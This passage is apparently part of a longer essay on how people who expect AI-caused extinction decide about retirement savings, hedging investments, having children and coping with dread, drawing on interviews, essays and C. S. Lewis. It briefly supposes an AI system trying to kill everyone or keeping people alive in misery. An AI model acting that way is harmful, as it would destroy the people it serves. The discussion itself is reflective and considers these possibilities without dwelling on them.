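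An older Business Insider feature by Rob Price, which the Chinese blogger 不懂经 (2026) republished and summarised in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, describes people who went further. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had less money each year than the year before. An AI researcher whom Price calls Henry gave a third of his income to AI safety groups and had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work. He estimated about a 50% chance that AI would become powerful enough to threaten humanity within a few years.

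He was also planning a shelter against an engineered disease, with a pressurised tent, air filters and three years of food, for less than 10,000 dollars. A company was selling ready-made versions for 39,000 dollars. A shelter like this helps only in a disaster that kills many people but leaves survivors somewhere to go afterwards. An AI system trying to kill everyone could presumably find the shelter or wait until the food ran out. The same money invested in a pension would be useful in many more futures.

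### If AI goes well but takes people's jobs

Elon Musk also tells people not to worry about retirement savings, but for the opposite reason. He expects AI and robots to make goods so cheap and incomes so high within 10 to 20 years that money could become irrelevant, IBTimes UK reports. Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School's pension research centre points out that greater wealth from AI does not guarantee everyone a share, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

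Gleave is saving more because he fears that superintelligent AI could eliminate jobs and leave him without an income. In that case savings could be worth far more than usual, so the value of saving depends on the futures in which people survive as well as on the chance of surviving. Suppose a woman thinks the possibilities are these:

| Future | Probability | Value of a saved dollar | Contribution |
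|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| AI makes everyone rich | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| AI takes her job and she gets little of the wealth | 15% | 3 | 0.45 |
| Much as today | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |

On average, a saved dollar is worth 0.71 times what it would be worth if she were certain of an ordinary retirement. If extinction were impossible and the other futures kept the same relative probabilities, the figure would be 1.42. The risk of extinction halves the value of saving, but still leaves it only 29% below its value in an ordinary retirement. Nearly two thirds of the 0.71 comes from a future that she thinks has a 15% chance, because a dollar would be worth much more there. For much the same reason, people working on AI risk should sometimes concentrate on worlds they think unlikely.

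Gleave has also bought shares in companies that could profit from AI, including the data-centre operators CoreWeave and Nebius and the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix. About half his investments are in broad global funds. He told Business Insider that if AI matters less than he expects, he will lose money but have many more years of earnings to make up for it. He has invested so that he is unlikely to lose his job and the value of his shares at the same time. Someone near retirement could not rely on future earnings this way.

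The hedge has weaknesses. AI could take his job while other companies make most of the profit. A successful campaign to halt development would probably also hurt these shares, giving a pessimist a financial reason to hope it fails. Yampolskiy avoids direct investments in laboratories that build advanced AI. Mowshowitz says that his own investments based on AI forecasts have done well, but he doesn't name them. His success may owe a lot to several good years for technology shares. Kirsch invests conservatively and would not advise people to stop saving, because the future is so uncertain and humanity can still influence it. In January 2026, seven specialists in personal finance and AI also told Business Insider that people should keep saving even if AI transforms the economy.

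### Whether to have children

Having children is much harder to hedge than saving. A person can save less for a while, but the choice to have a child is all or nothing and can't be postponed forever. Krueger has chosen not to have children, and the summaries of his interview list this among the ways his fears have affected his life. In a 2023 post, Mowshowitz counts having children among the choices that keep their value across many possible futures.

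*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) is an essay on living with the belief that the world will probably end soon. Its author had become a parent the year before. Wanting to look after the child made the forecast more painful, because the author could not promise their daughter a good life and didn't know whether she would even reach adolescence. The author's wife wrote the girl a letter admitting that they might not be able to offer her a good world, but she hoped they could offer a good childhood and a house full of love.

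How long such a child can expect to live depends on both the yearly risk and how long the danger lasts. Suppose extinction has a 50% chance in the next ten years and the child would otherwise live to 80. If the same yearly risk continues forever, her life expectancy is about 14 years and she has a 29% chance of reaching 18. If the danger ends after ten years, her life expectancy is about 42 years, because she has a 50% chance of living to 80. Two couples who agree about the next decade could reasonably make different decisions if only one expects the danger to pass.

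People also disagree about what a short life is worth. Some think ten happy years are good for a child even if she then dies, so the possibility of an early death is no reason to avoid having children. Others think parents should not expose a child to such a high risk of a frightening death when she can't agree to it. A few also worry about futures in which AI keeps people alive in misery, though many in the field consider these very unlikely. If AI goes well, a child might live much longer than 80 years.

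For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, and people still had families, so a high risk of early death needn't make family life unbearable. This history is a weaker guide to what people should choose, because most of those parents had little control over whether they had children, and they expected some of their children to survive.

Raising a child also takes years of attention that a researcher might have given to reducing the risk, and that matters. But one researcher's lost time rarely changes humanity's odds much, and she may work less well if she gives up a family she badly wants. Wanting to protect a child might also keep her motivated. People who never wanted children don't need a high risk estimate to justify not having them.

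The hardest mistake to undo is putting off having children in expectation of extinction until it is too late, when extinction then does not happen. Egg freezing can keep the option open for some women, including some mentioned in the older Business Insider feature, but it does not guarantee a pregnancy. A couple who have a child and turn out to be right about extinction will have the grief that the guide describes, but they will also have had the years with their child.

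### Accepting the feeling without accepting the outcome

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares holding a high risk estimate to having a terminally ill relative with an uncertain but small number of years left, except that everyone else has the illness too. The author thinks people should still pursue as much of what they value as possible, as they would at any other time, including by "sowing" for the future and "harvesting" good things now.

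One reason not to put all effort into the future is that people need rest, play and company to work well. Another is that the future may not come, in which case they will have had only what they enjoyed beforehand. Someone who never enjoys anything may also forget what she is trying to save. According to the guide, expecting doom shifts the balance a little towards the present, but each person's needs matter more. It argues that losing 999,000 of your million dollars in a fire would be no reason to burn the last thousand.

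The guide's advice on feelings draws on treatments such as acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful emotions instead of fighting them. According to the guide, a person can accept that she feels dread and still refuse to accept extinction. She may change the feeling by correcting a mistaken belief or improving the situation, but she should not persuade herself that a poor plan will work or fill her days with distractions so that she never has to think about the danger.

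The author still eats good meals, listens to music and plays with their daughter, and lets the sadness be there at the same time. This sometimes spoils the moment a little, but the sadness is more likely to fade into the background for a while when the author stops fighting it. The guide describes one person's experience, and other people may find that the feeling doesn't fade. Therapists use related methods for many kinds of distress, but they did not design them for people who expect everyone to die.

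The guide also suggests that how hard people work should depend on where they are on the logistic success curve. In the steep middle, where extra effort most changes the chance of success, they should work more and play less. Near the bottom, it makes less sense to sacrifice the present. This can be thought of as a trade between versions of oneself in different worlds, in which the version whose work matters more works longer hours and the other has more leisure. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for easing off. However, tired people have a motive to decide that they are near the bottom of the curve, because that would justify working less.

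### Keeping ordinary life separate

In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, an essayist called Sarah describes living in both a fast world, where AI will transform everything within a few years, and a slow one, where she has plenty of time and can waste a day. She can bear to think in the fast world for only minutes or hours at a time. She admits that the slow world is a form of denial, but thinks that people working on AI risk should work in the fast world and live in the slow one, which the guide seems to forbid.

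*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, a companion to the guide, approves of putting the fear aside for an afternoon, which might help someone enjoy a picnic, but objects to trying to avoid it all the time. It also mentions theories of grief in which people alternate between facing a loss and getting on with life, a pattern close to what Sarah describes.

The two therefore disagree less than they seem to. Someone who thinks about extinction at work and forgets it at dinner could satisfy both of them, as long as she can recall it when a decision requires it. Sarah's approach becomes risky if someone makes all her big personal decisions in the same frame of mind. A woman who always thinks about her pension in the slow world may never ask whether her forecast should affect it. If she thinks about it only at the end of a frightening day at work, she may empty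 the account. She could avoid both mistakes by reviewing her savings once a year on a date she chose in advance.

The essays differ more on friendship. Sarah worries that short timelines make her judge friends for spending their lives on things that won't matter, and she finds it easier to be with them in the slow world. The companion piece argues that people should learn to value such friendships even while believing they may not last long. This is better for anyone who can manage it, because a friendship that depends on not thinking about the forecast may suffer whenever the news is bad.

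Another writer, Valentine, gives a practical test for fear: if your body is reacting as it would to an emergency, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are misperceiving your situation. AI may be an emergency for governments, but no one can fix it by lying awake. Valentine advises gently bringing attention back to the body, such as by noticing one's breathing. The companion piece questions whether people must get rid of fear before they can do useful work, but endorses the advice.

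### Lewis and the atomic bomb

C. S. Lewis addressed a similar question in his 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". If a bomb was going to destroy everyone, he wrote, people should be doing sensible and human things when it came, such as praying, teaching, bathing the children or playing tennis, rather than huddling together thinking about bombs. He added that bombs might break our bodies but "need not dominate our minds".

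The companion piece approves of this passage but criticizes Lewis as passive, because he treats the bomb as something that either comes or doesn't. Ordinary people in democracies can at least lobby their governments and talk to their neighbours about AI. The piece also rejects his argument that the bomb would only make readers die sooner than they would have anyway. Losing decades of life is worth being upset about, even for someone who would have died eventually. Lewis added that the universe will in the end become lifeless with or without atomic bombs, which the piece says is no comfort at all.

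The charge of passivity is fair to the quoted passages, since none of the sensible activities Lewis lists would make a nuclear war less likely. But he was telling frightened people how to spend their days, and most of his readers had very little influence over nuclear weapons. His advice also applies to people who do have some influence. A campaigner who writes to her representative in the morning still has to decide how to spend the afternoon, and spending it thinking about extinction won't make her letter more effective.

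Soares has rewritten the passage to include trying to prevent the disaster. If the bomb comes, he said on Nicholas Thompson's podcast, "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties." According to Gioino, he also said that he does everything he can to prevent extinction. His version suits a man whose job is campaigning. Most people would find it exhausting to live that way all the time, and they can lobby for a treaty and still play tennis.

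In the same interview Soares came close to Lewis's view of mood. Sözcü's *Google mühendisi '10 yıl içinde hepimiz öleceğiz' diyerek kehanetini açıkladı*, a Turkish report, quotes him saying that humanity may be living for the first time under the threat of everyone dying at once, but that individuals have always lived with the threat of disease and war. He said all we can do is our best, and try to live a good life. Unlike Lewis, he also campaigns to remove the threat. His remark implies that a person's mood need not worsen with her forecast, since feeling worse doesn't make anyone safer.

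### When mood changes the forecast

The guide also notes that expecting doom can cause depression, which in turn makes every prediction gloomier. It adds that some people find uncertainty so uncomfortable that they would rather be sure of disaster, and that someone who has given up all hope has less to fear from bad news. The author feels this pull but still suggests a chance of perhaps 3 or 5% that things go well.

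The guide recommends sleep, proper meals and company for ordinary low mood. According to the guide, someone who can't think about anything except doom may have an anxiety problem as well as whatever worry the facts justify. For that it suggests exposure and response prevention, a treatment in which people face what frightens them without using their habits for calming themselves. A therapist can help with the anxiety without having an opinion about AI.

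People may make lasting decisions about money and children based on a forecast that their mood has distorted. If a man's p(doom) rises from 50% to 90% over a winter when his mood is low and he has learned nothing new about AI, he should wait until he has recovered before cashing in his pension or telling his partner he no longer wants a child.
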